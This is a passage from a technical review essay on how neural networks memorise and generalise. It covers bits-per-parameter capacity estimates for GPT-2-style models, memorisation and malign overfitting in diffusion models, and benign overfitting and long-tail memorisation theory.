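where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of x that one can write with the help of the models listed after the bar. Nobody can compute the shortest description in general, so they estimate it from probabilities. A standard method called arithmetic coding can compress a text to about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability that a model gives it. With both models available, one uses whichever gives the shorter code. The estimate is then

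max(0, log₂ p_θ̂(x) − log₂ p_θ(x))

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 70, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. If the trained model needs 120, the estimate of memorisation is zero. A reference model that can do arithmetic gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ a high probability, so the trained model's correct answer no longer counts as memorised.

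Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences to find the most that a model can store. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, and every token was drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries 11 bits and a sequence 704 bits. The best reference model is known exactly, because it gives every token the same probability. No sequence contains information about another, so if a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must be information it has stored about that sequence.

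Morris and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained each model for a million updates on batches of 2,048 sequences. The models stored small datasets completely. As the dataset grew, the total number of stored bits levelled off, and the researchers took the highest total over all dataset sizes as the model's capacity. This capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

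The largest model in their main table has 6.86 million parameters and stored 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter. That is about 3.1 megabytes, or about 35,700 random sequences of 704 bits each. Each parameter takes up 16 bits of memory, so the model used less than a quarter of that space to store its training data.

Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, a gain of 9 per cent, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter.

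### How reliable is the figure of 3.6 bits?

Gradient descent may not find the best way to store a dataset, so each of these measurements is a lower limit. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) obtained a similar figure in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* for a 2.2-million-parameter model that had already trained on ordinary text. Their measurements rose from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 updates to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, doubling the length of training added only 2 to 4 per cent.

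Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies tuned and trained their models too little, especially on large datasets. With a fixed number of updates, each example is shown fewer times as the dataset grows. Morris and colleagues showed each model about two billion sequences in total, so each sequence appeared roughly 57,000 times in a dataset of 35,700 but only 256 times in a dataset of eight million. This probably explains why, on their largest dataset, one model had stored only about 55 per cent of the usual total when training ended. The highest total across all dataset sizes is less affected, because it can come from a smaller dataset.

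Basareh and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on random facts such as an invented capital for an invented country. Every update included every fact, and a run could last 40,000 updates. They looked for the narrowest network that recalled all the facts. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width needed grew only logarithmically, which seems to contradict the idea that networks store a fixed number of bits per parameter.

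The contradiction disappears when one counts all the parameters. For 49,920 facts, the transformer's layers had only 4,617 parameters, but the table that assigns a list of numbers to each name had about 316,000. Storage levelled off at slightly more than 2 bits per parameter across the whole network. This result, even with careful tuning, is therefore no evidence that 3.6 bits per parameter is far too low.

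Two other measurements used simpler tasks. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, a small network learned a random table of zeros and ones. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers on short inputs with random labels.

| Study | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, 16-bit precision | 3.51 on average |
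| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, 32-bit precision | 3.83 on average |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, small added set of weights trained | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled | 2.04 to 2.19 for 1,560 facts or more |
| *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* | Random table of bits | about 2 |
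| Song and Ye | Random labels | about 0.785 |

These results do not all estimate the same constant. Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall, while Morris and colleagues also counted partly stored sequences. Capacity also depends on where the parameters are. Tan and colleagues tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the layers that process each token separately, and 2.03 when attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

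Measured capacity can also be low for reasons unrelated to storage. An adapter on an untrained network stored 0.71 bits per parameter because the fixed network could not produce confident predictions. After Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that scaled up the network's outputs, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 is well supported for small GPT-style models trained for a long time on random sequences, but it is a rough guide for other networks and tasks.

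### From random strings to text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. They measured each dataset's size in bits after compression by the reference model. The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded that capacity, at around 100,000 sequences. They suggest that when a model can no longer store every example separately, it has to save space by sharing information between them, which produces generalisation.

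The timing fits this explanation, but random sequences, which share no patterns, also produced double descent when the data exceeded the model's capacity. Test loss on random data can recover only because the model's predictions become less confident, and some of the improvement on text may have the same cause.

Models can also generalise when they have far more capacity than they need to memorise their training data. Storing the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits for each parameter of the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained. That network could memorise even random labels, but it generalised well when trained on the correct ones. Song and Ye found that transformers with more than enough estimated capacity to memorise a set of arithmetic problems often generalised immediately. When researchers increase the size of a network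 but keep the dataset fixed, the second descent occurs in the larger networks, which have the most spare capacity.

The long training also affects the result. If the text models trained on the same schedule as the models for random strings, each of 100,000 sequences appeared about 20,000 times. A model could learn general patterns early in such a run and later make overconfident predictions that hide them. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, possibly because common practices such as stopping training early prevent it.

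The measure of memorisation is less reliable for text than for random strings, because nobody knows the true distribution of text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) warns that a model may give a text a higher probability than the reference model does because it has seen that text, because it has learned reusable patterns the reference model lacks, or both. For example, if the reference model knows little Japanese, a model that has learned some Japanese grammar will seem to have memorised Japanese sentences.

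The estimate of memorisation can also be too low. Morris and colleagues used two reference models for text. One had the same number of parameters as the tested model and was trained on the whole dataset. The other, which they call an oracle, was whichever model compressed the evaluation text best, and it could be much larger. Suppose the oracle needs 200 bits to encode a passage, while the tested model would need 230 using general knowledge alone. If the tested model has stored 20 bits about the passage, it needs 210. This is still more than the oracle needs, so the estimated memorisation is zero.

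Memorisation measured against the oracle rises with dataset size and then falls. Part of the fall could be due to the small model dropping behind the oracle, as Morris and colleagues partly acknowledge. The fall therefore does not prove that the model has replaced stored examples with general knowledge.

Their analysis of individual passages suggests that recurrence matters in text too. They trained a model of 20 million parameters on about 65,000 mostly English sequences, more than it could store. The passages it memorised most had unusually rare words, and 17 of the top 20 contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The training data contained many examples of English patterns but few of Japanese ones. This evidence is indirect, because rare words also take more bits to encode and so leave more to memorise.

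### Room for examples or evidence about features?

The recurrence and capacity explanations could both be right, if a network stops storing examples reliably when it runs out of room and repeated appearances make features learnable. A rough calculation shows how this might work in the toy network, which has 20,000 weights and 10,000 biases. Recording which of the 10,000 features are active in an example takes about 114 bits, and coarsely recording the ten active values brings the total to about 150. The weights have to supply this information because the two hidden numbers cannot. The network would have room for about 700 examples at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 160 at Song and Ye's 0.785.

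The disordered range began at about 700 examples in the original experiment and about 100 in Jermyn's replication. The close match is partly luck, since the estimates of capacity come from transformers and the choice of 150 bits is somewhat arbitrary. But the calculation suggests that the toy network runs out of storage capacity long before its features have appeared ten times. Between those two points, it could neither store all its examples nor learn the features, which would explain the disorder. Jermyn's weight-decay test does not address this possibility, because it measured when features appeared, not when storage began to fail.

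For text, the order would be reversed. Common words and grammatical patterns recur thousands of times in even a small dataset, so a language model has enough evidence to learn them as features before it runs out of capacity to store examples. Whether it learns them while it can still store every example would then depend on factors such as the length of training and whether it learns the memorising or the generalising solution faster.

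Increasing the toy network's hidden dimensions from two to four, which raises the number of parameters from 30,000 to 50,000, could test this. If capacity alone determines when features appear, the dataset size at which they appear should grow about 1.7 times, but if recurrence does, it should stay the same. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because a larger hidden space can also represent more features.

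Training a transformer on artificial sequences would give a clearer answer. Each sequence could contain an example of a simple rule surrounded by random tokens. The experimenter could then vary the number of random tokens without changing how often each rule appears. Storing random tokens takes up room in the model but provides no information about the rules. If lack of room causes the switch, adding them should make the model learn the rules from fewer sequences, whereas if recurrence causes it, the number of sequences needed should hardly change. The experimenter would have to show every sequence the same number of times in each run, and check the model's internal representation of the rules as well as its test loss.

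## Do image generators store examples in the same way?

A simple image generator can store each training image in the weights of a separate hidden unit, whereas the toy network packed all its stored examples into two shared dimensions. When there are many varied training images, the generator's units represent general patterns instead, and some large generators appear to both store individual images and represent general patterns. Many generators have enough capacity to copy their training images, so whether they do also depends on how long they are trained.

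### Why a perfect fit can only copy

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. To train one, researchers add noise to training images and teach a network, the denoiser, to recover the clean image. The loss is the squared difference between the denoiser's output and the clean image. For a noisy input y, the output with the lowest expected loss is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each one is. If the only clean images are the training images x₁, …, xₙ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, this average is

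f(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Suppose the squared distances from y to two training images are 1 and 1.5. When σ = 1, the nearer image has 1.28 times the weight of the other, so the output is a blend. When σ = 0.1, it has about 70 billion times the weight, so the output is almost identical to the nearer image. Generation ends at very low noise, so a model with this denoiser produces a training image. A diffusion model that produces new images has therefore not reached the exact minimum of its training loss.

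### One hidden unit for each image

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a denoiser with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁ᵀx)

Here x is a list of d pixel values, and W₁ and W₂ have one column for each hidden unit. A unit's column in W₁ is the pattern it responds to, and its column in W₂ is what it adds to the output. The network has no biases. The training loss is the denoising loss at one fixed noise level, plus weight decay of strength λ.

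Their main theorem assumes that the training images form well-separated clusters. The distance from each image to its cluster's average must be at most a fraction α of that average's length. The cosine of the angle between any two cluster averages must be at most β, which must be negative, so the averages point more than 90 degrees apart. A hidden unit aligned with one cluster then receives negative input from images in the others, and ReLU sets its activation to zero.

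Each image activates only its own cluster's block of units, so the network behaves like a separate linear denoiser for each cluster. Linear denoising has an exact solution. If the columns of X_k are the images in cluster k, the block keeps the leading eigenvectors of X_kX_kᵀ, the directions along which those images are strongest, and shrinks each according to its strength relative to the noise. According to the theorem, the full network has a local minimum (a point where no small change to the weights reduces the loss) close to this solution, with W₁ = W₂.

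If the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, each image can be its own cluster. The columns of both matrices are then scaled copies of the training images, rᵢxᵢ, and any spare columns are zero. Without weight decay, rᵢ² = 1/(‖xᵢ‖² + σ²). For a noisy version of image i, only unit i is strongly active, and the average output is

xᵢ · ‖xᵢ‖² / (‖xᵢ‖² + σ²)

For an image of length 1 and σ = 0.2, this is the training image at 96 per cent of its strength. The network removes noise in every direction except along the image itself, so its loss stays below σ², or 0.04, however many pixels the image has. A network that returned its input unchanged would have a loss of dσ², which is 40 for an image of a thousand pixels.

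These columns do the same job as the data-point features in the toy network, but each additional image takes up another hidden unit instead of requiring larger weights.

When there are far more images than hidden units, the network cannot have a unit for every image. Zhang and colleagues assume that each cluster comes from a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud of possible images. They show that the network has a local minimum at which each block approximates the best denoiser for its cloud that the available units allow. If the images in a cluster have an average squared strength s along some direction, the block keeps a fraction s/(s + σ²) of the input in that direction. With σ = 0.2, it keeps 96 per cent when s = 1 but only 20 per cent when s = 0.01. The error due to limited data is inversely proportional to the number of images in the cluster, so two networks trained on different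 large samples should learn nearly the same denoiser.

The researchers checked both cases on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. In a network trained on five faces, the columns of W₁ were recognisable copies of those faces. In a network trained on 10,000, the columns showed general facial patterns, and the network generated new faces. Given an unfamiliar face with added noise, the first network returned an image resembling a training face, while the second preserved the structure of the input.

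These runs differed in their training settings as well as in the number of images. The network with 10,000 faces had weight decay a hundred times weaker and trained for 80 times as many updates. Both changes would normally make memorisation easier, so they are unlikely to explain why this network generalised.

### Spiky and balanced activations

The two solutions produce different patterns of hidden activity. When the network has stored an image, a noisy copy of that image strongly activates one unit and leaves the rest near zero. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern a spiky representation. When the network has learned a cluster's general structure, an image from the cluster activates many units in the block, a pattern they call a balanced representation.

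They measure spikiness by the standard deviation of the activations across units. Suppose the squared activations of 100 units add up to 1. If one unit has an activation of 1 and the others have activations of 0, the standard deviation is about 0.1. If every unit has an activation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.

This measure depends on stored images having their own units, so it would not work in the toy network, where all the stored examples share two units.

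One denoiser can contain both kinds of representation. Zhang and colleagues consider a dataset in which some clusters are exact copies of one image and others contain many different images. At the corresponding local minimum, each duplicated image has its own column, while the varied clusters have blocks that capture their general structure. A generator trained on real data could therefore memorise the duplicates and generalise from the rest.

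Their formulas also imply a threshold for storage. If an image appears c times in a dataset of n images, its column is non-zero only when

c/n > λ/‖x‖²

When λ = 0.0001, an image of length 1 must make up more than one ten-thousandth of the dataset. Jermyn's rule for repeated examples in the toy network also depends on an example's share of the dataset, but the threshold there comes from competition with features for limited space rather than from weight decay, as it does here.

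### Tests on larger generators

Zhang and colleagues looked for spikes in the activations of three much larger models. The first, Stable Diffusion 1.4, generates images from text and was trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. The second was a diffusion transformer (DiT) trained on part of ImageNet, and the third was EDM, a convolutional diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with some images duplicated. In all three, memorised images produced spikier activations than new ones.

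They used this difference to build a detector. It adds a little noise to a generated image, passes the result through the network without a text prompt, and calculates the standard deviation of the activations in one layer. If that value is above a chosen threshold, the detector classifies the image as memorised. The table compares this detector with an earlier one that also works without the prompt. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen memorised image scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, so guessing gives 0.5.

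| Generator | AUC | Memorised images found at 1% false alarms | Earlier method: AUC | Earlier method: found at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.987 | 96.1% | 0.956 | 91.5% |
| DiT | 0.995 | 91.2% | 0.971 | 52.8% |
| EDM | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.713 | 1.3% |

The best method that uses the prompt performs equally well on Stable Diffusion, with an AUC of 0.986 and the same detection rate, but takes twice as long.

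The test sets made detection easier than it would be in practice. For DiT and EDM, the researchers counted an image as memorised if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, which excluded the ambiguous cases. Half of the test images were memorised. If only one generated image in a thousand were a copy, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean about ten false alarms for every copy found. The results are good evidence that spikes accompany clear cases of copying, but they don't establish that the large models store each image in a single unit.

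A second test examined how the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. Near a memorised image, the output varied mainly along the direction of that image, as the theory predicts for a stored column. Near a new image, it varied along several directions that reflected the structure of similar images.

Memorised images were also harder to edit by steering, or adding a chosen vector to a model's activations. The researchers generated 100 images in a target style with Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged their activations, and added this average at varying strengths while the model generated other images. New images took on the style gradually, while memorised ones hardly changed until the vector was strong enough and then changed abruptly. This evidence is weaker than the detection results because it consists of example images, not a measured success rate.

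### What the denoiser theory leaves open

The theorem shows that certain local minima exist, but not that training will reach them. Other solutions can have the same loss, for example if several units together store an image. In the experiments, several common training methods found solutions with one image per column. Zhang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on how methods in the Adam family adjust weights.

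The requirement that clusters point more than 90 degrees apart is very restrictive. If every pair of clusters has a cosine of −0.1 or less, there can be at most 11 clusters, because with any more, the sum of their unit vectors would have a negative squared length. The researchers chose their five faces to be clearly separated. When they trained on overlapping images, the network still memorised them, but its columns formed roughly perpendicular patterns from which it could rebuild the images. A network can therefore have memorised its training images even if none is recognisable in its weights.

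The theorem also covers only one noise level, while a real generator usually uses the same network for all noise levels. The experiments are reassuring, since the small denoiser learned similar columns at σ = 0.2, 1 and 5, though it memorised less exactly at higher noise.

A larger gap is that the theory predicts generalisation when there are far fewer hidden units than images, but generators with enough capacity to memorise their training sets also produce new images. The final minimum of the loss cannot explain this, because a model with that much capacity copies its training images there.

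### Malign overfitting

In ordinary regression, an overparameterised model can often fit noisy targets exactly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Denoising is also regression, but overfitting harms it. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) attribute this difference to reusing each image with different noise.

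The researchers trained U-Nets, convolutional networks common in image generation, with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 small greyscale faces. Training normally adds new noise each time it uses an image. Here, each image had a fixed set of m noisy copies, so the researchers could identify when a network fitted all of them. They also derived exact learning curves for a simpler network with p hidden units, in which training changes only the output weights.

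In the simpler network, the test loss falls until p is close to the number of images, n. It then rises to a peak at p = nm and falls to a plateau. At this peak, the number of adjustable weights, pd, equals the number of target values, nmd (d pixels for each of the nm noisy copies). The plateau is higher than the first minimum, especially at low noise. The U-Nets showed the same overall pattern.

In practice, m is roughly the number of passes through the dataset, about 2,000 for one standard model trained on CIFAR-10. With 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, the formula gives a peak at about 300 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues warn that this count may not hold for U-Nets in general, but it suggests that practical models are well below the peak and that their test loss still rises with size.

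To explain the high plateau, they divide the error into variance and bias. Variance measures how much the learned denoiser changes from one training set to another, and bias measures how far the average learned denoiser is from the correct one. Past the peak, both decrease in ordinary regression, but in diffusion models only the variance does, and the bias keeps growing.

The simpler network overfits benignly when it trains on one noisy copy of each image. With many copies, the noisy inputs around each image all have that image as their target. Training still favours solutions that work for fresh noise on the same images, much as in ordinary regression, but the best such solution is the denoiser that copies the training images. The researchers call this malign overfitting, and it already appears with two copies per image.

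Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove a related result that holds for any network design. When the noise is low enough, a denoiser can be close to both the copying solution and the correct one only if the number of training images grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of ways the images can vary. This is because the two solutions are far apart unless the training images densely cover the space of possible images.

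The theorem's bound is weaker at practical noise levels. For images of 3,072 numbers, one version of the bound requires more than one training image only when the lowest noise level σ is below about 0.002. Farghly and colleagues mention common settings that correspond to about 0.045 and 0.0045, so their experiments matter more for practice. They trained U-Nets of increasing size to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. As size increased, the models produced poor images, then new images, then copies, and the test error fell and then rose.

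They conclude that diffusion models do not show double descent, whereas the study with fixed noisy copies found it. The results are compatible, because the peak moves to larger models as m grows and disappears with unlimited noise draws. Both studies find that large models do worse if they train to convergence. In the U-Nets with fixed copies, stopping training at the best moment made the test loss fall steadily as the models grew.

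### Generalising first and copying later

Early stopping works because diffusion models learn to generate good images well before they start to copy. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when each happens in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, using a U-Net with 4 million parameters trained on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

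Image quality peaked after about 100,000 updates, regardless of the number of training images. Copying began after roughly 300 updates per training image, or about 310,000 updates for 1,024 images and 9.8 million for 32,768. By these figures, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images would start to copy before its image quality peaked. Wider networks reached both points sooner, by about the same factor.

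The delay before the model began copying was still proportional to the number of images when every update used the whole dataset. Each image had then appeared equally often after a given number of updates, whatever the dataset's size, so the delay can't be explained just by the model seeing each image less often in a larger dataset.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, derive the two times for very wide networks, whose training separates into independent patterns that the network learns at different speeds. The time needed to learn a pattern is proportional to nm/(dλ), where λ now stands for the pattern's strength in a table of similarities between all the noisy training images. Patterns common to the whole dataset have strengths of about nm/d, so the learning time does not depend on n. Patterns specific to one image's noisy copies have strengths of about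 m, so the time is proportional to n/d. These take longer to learn in larger datasets because they depend on a single image, which accounts for only 1/n of the loss, whereas every image contributes to learning a common pattern. Adding a penalty aimed at the weak patterns suppressed memorisation in ordinary U-Nets too, which is evidence that these patterns cause it.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportional delay in a wider range of image and language diffusion models. They also trained models with 400 to 700 million parameters on sentences from an artificial grammar, which let them check whether new sentences obeyed the rules. One grammar, with three levels of rules, took about 4,096 examples to learn. With 256 examples, the model produced valid sentences only when it began to copy its training data. With 16,384, it produced new sentences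 before it began to copy, and fewer than 15 per cent of them contained errors.

These models had more than enough capacity to store their training sentences, so here too generalisation did not depend on running out of it. A model could learn only the rules it had enough evidence for, and whether it went on to copy the training sentences depended on how long training lasted.

Early stopping cannot make up for too little training data. Favero and colleagues trained a model on 1,024 sentences from a five-level grammar that took about 10,000 to learn. The model learned the rules for short stretches of a sentence but never the deepest rules, and it produced fully valid sentences only when it copied training sentences. Two models trained on separate sets of sentences produced nearly the same outputs until they began to memorise, and then their outputs diverged.

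Even a model stopped at the best time may have memorised some of its training data. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, in *Early-stopping Too Late?*, report traces of memorisation before overfitting begins. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, describe a middle phase between generalisation and copying in their analysis of very wide networks. In that phase, the network fits its training targets through narrow peaks around the training data, but otherwise treats its input as pure noise.

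Duplicates are a particular problem for early stopping. If an image's share of the loss determines how quickly a model memorises it, an image that appears c times should take about 1/c as long to memorise. Among 32,768 faces, one that appeared 100 times would be at risk after about 98,000 updates, just as image quality peaked. The timing experiments did not test this prediction, but it would explain how a generator could produce mostly new images and still copy the few that appear repeatedly in its training data.

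## Can one network learn a rule and store its exceptions?

A network can both learn a rule and store its exceptions if it has enough directions that the rule does not need. The stored exceptions then have little effect on predictions for new inputs. When rare cases make up much of the data, storing them can improve accuracy. The most exact results come from models whose features stay fixed during training, so it is less certain that these results apply to the hidden layers of trained networks.

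The older view was that storing examples and generalising from them compete. A polynomial that passes through every point in a noisy data set swings widely between the points, because each coefficient affects the whole curve, so correcting one point changes predictions everywhere. Similarly, the toy network had room for only about five directions, so each repeated example it stored displaced a feature.

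### Absorbing noise harmlessly

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the minimum-norm solution overfits benignly, meaning that it fits noisy labels exactly but still predicts almost as well as the best linear model.

Suppose each input has one strong coordinate with variance 1, which determines the correct label, and 10,000 irrelevant weak coordinates, each with variance 0.0001. Each of the 100 training labels contains a random error of about 1. An example's weak coordinates work like a fingerprint. The squared length of each fingerprint is about 1, but the overlap between two of them is only about 0.01. The model can therefore fit an error of 1 in one label by adding that example's fingerprint to its weights, which changes its prediction for any other input by only about 0.01. The 100 changes have random signs, so together they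 shift the prediction for a new input by about 0.1. Fitting all the noise therefore adds only about 0.01 to the model's squared error on new inputs.

The model still learns the rule, because the strong coordinate can fit the regular part of the labels with much smaller weights. In this example, the strong coordinate's weight is about 100/101 of the correct value. If each weak coordinate had a variance of 0.01, their total variance would be 100 and the strong coordinate would get only about half its correct weight, because the model would also use the weak coordinates to fit much of the rule.

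Bartlett and colleagues' theorem covers any pattern of variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … . With n examples and label noise of variance σ², the noise increases the squared error by an amount proportional, up to constant factors, to

σ² (k/n + n/R_k), where R_k = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Both sums run over the directions after the first k. Here k is the smallest number of strong directions we can set aside so that the total variance of the rest is at least a constant multiple of n times their largest variance. R_k is an effective count of the weak directions, which equals their actual number when their variances are equal. In the example, k = 1 and R_k = 10,000, so the expression in brackets is 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.02.

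Benign overfitting therefore requires far fewer strong directions than examples, and far more weak ones. If there are exactly as many directions as examples and all are equally strong, the noise does substantial harm however large the dataset is. This is the interpolation threshold, where the test error of linear regression peaks.

Large models do not automatically meet these conditions. Bartlett and colleagues found that when there are infinitely many directions and their variances fall as a power of their rank, with a logarithmic correction, overfitting is benign only for a very narrow range of decay rates. Many more patterns of variance allow benign overfitting when the number of directions is large but finite. The outcome also depends on how "smallest" weights are defined. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that when "smallest" means the smallest sum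 of absolute values, the outcome can be very different for Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* distinguishes ordinary overfitting, which distorts the whole function, from benign overfitting, which distorts it only near the stored examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, point out that wherever theorists have proved overfitting benign, a suitably regularised model that does not fit the noise can predict just as well. These proofs therefore give no reason to store examples.

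### Why rare examples may be worth storing

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that the best possible accuracy can require memorisation when data have a long tail of rare cases. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, poses and backgrounds, and some of these subpopulations are so rare that a dataset of n images contains only one example. If a model cannot classify a subpopulation until it has trained on an example of it, memorising the only example raises accuracy by about the subpopulation's share of all images. This gain is about 1/n for a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of images, and almost nothing for one that is far rarer.

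A single example does not show how common its subpopulation is, so a learning algorithm can memorise the useful examples only if it also memorises useless ones, including outliers and some incorrect labels. It does not need to memorise an incorrect label on a common kind of image, because similar images indicate the correct one.

Feldman calculates how much not memorising increases a model's error when there are 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. If there are ten equally common classes and the model guesses the labels of these examples, its error is about 7 percentage points above the best possible error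 of about 15 per cent.

The argument concerns the memorisation of labels, which is narrower than the storage in bits that Morris and colleagues measured. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, Feldman defines it as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without i]

where h is the trained model. A network can score 1 on an odd photograph of a bobsled without storing enough detail to reproduce the picture.

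Feldman and Zhang estimated these scores by training thousands of networks on random 70 per cent subsets of the data and comparing the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. They were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled images, as the theory predicts. Removing them from the training data lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

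They also looked for memorised images that helped with particular test images. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. Retraining without the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Nearly all the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent.

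Part of this benefit is an artefact of the dataset. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so a network that had stored the training image had in effect already seen the test image. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs were weaker, and most of these were similar-looking images from different sources.

Later experiments suggest that the value of memorising depends on how much data each category has. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) describes retraining an ImageNet network after removing either the images that most affected their own predictions or those that least affected them. Removing the second group, which are typical images, reduced accuracy more. Rare images may still be useful, but the result limits how much of a network's accuracy can be credited to memorisation.

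*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests the dependence more directly, using a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images. When a training penalty suppressed memorisation, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. Feldman's argument predicts this pattern, although a strong penalty might also hinder rare classes in other ways. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

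Storing a rare case may also help a network with other cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorised rare features can help a network make predictions about new combinations of them. The essay on memorisation and generalisation gives another reason, with penguins as its example. Fitting penguins with the same pattern as other birds might distort the pattern, whereas storing them as an exception leaves it intact.

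### A rule and random facts in one predictor

Feldman argues that memorising is useful because it improves accuracy on new data. It is also useful when information follows no pattern and the goal is simply to recall it. A language model needs the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped", but it also has to know that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a task that requires both.

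Each input x is a list of d random numbers from a standard bell curve. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows the rule

y = sign(w⋆ · x / √d)

where w⋆ is a fixed, hidden list of weights, called the teacher. With probability ε, the example is a "fact", and its label is +1 or −1 at random. The learner receives n labelled examples and has no information about which ones are facts.

During training, the facts are indistinguishable from label noise, but the researchers score the result differently. The rule error is the fraction of new inputs on which the trained model disagrees with the teacher. The fact error is the fraction of the random training labels that it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. A model that had learned the rule perfectly but memorised none of the facts would have a rule error of 0 and a fact error of 0.5, because half of the facts agree with the rule by chance.

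The main example has ε = 0.1 and α = n/d = 2/(1 − ε), or about 2.22 training examples per input dimension, of which two follow the rule. With so little data, even the best possible learner has a rule error of 0.2008.

The researchers compare a linear model, which has one weight per input dimension, with kernel models. A kernel model predicts from the similarity between the new input and each training input:

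f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K is a fixed measure of similarity. Each kernel in this analysis corresponds to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of random weights, in which training changes only the output weights. The ReLU kernel comes from hidden units that use ReLU, and the erf kernel from units that use an S-shaped function. In every model, training minimises the loss plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights.

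When d is large, only two properties of the kernel affect the errors. Let ρ be the similarity x · x′/d between two inputs, so that ρ is close to 0 for two unrelated inputs and close to 1 for an input and itself. Then

μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first, μ₁², is the slope of the kernel at zero similarity. It determines how strongly each example affects predictions for other inputs, and the model learns the rule through these effects. The second, μ⋆², is the part of an input's similarity to itself that this slope does not account for. It lets the model change its output for one training example with almost no effect on its outputs for other inputs, as the fingerprints do in benign overfitting.

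For the squared-error loss, the exact solution shows how these quantities divide the work. For training example i, it satisfies

yᵢ = (shared part) + μ⋆²wᵢ + λwᵢ

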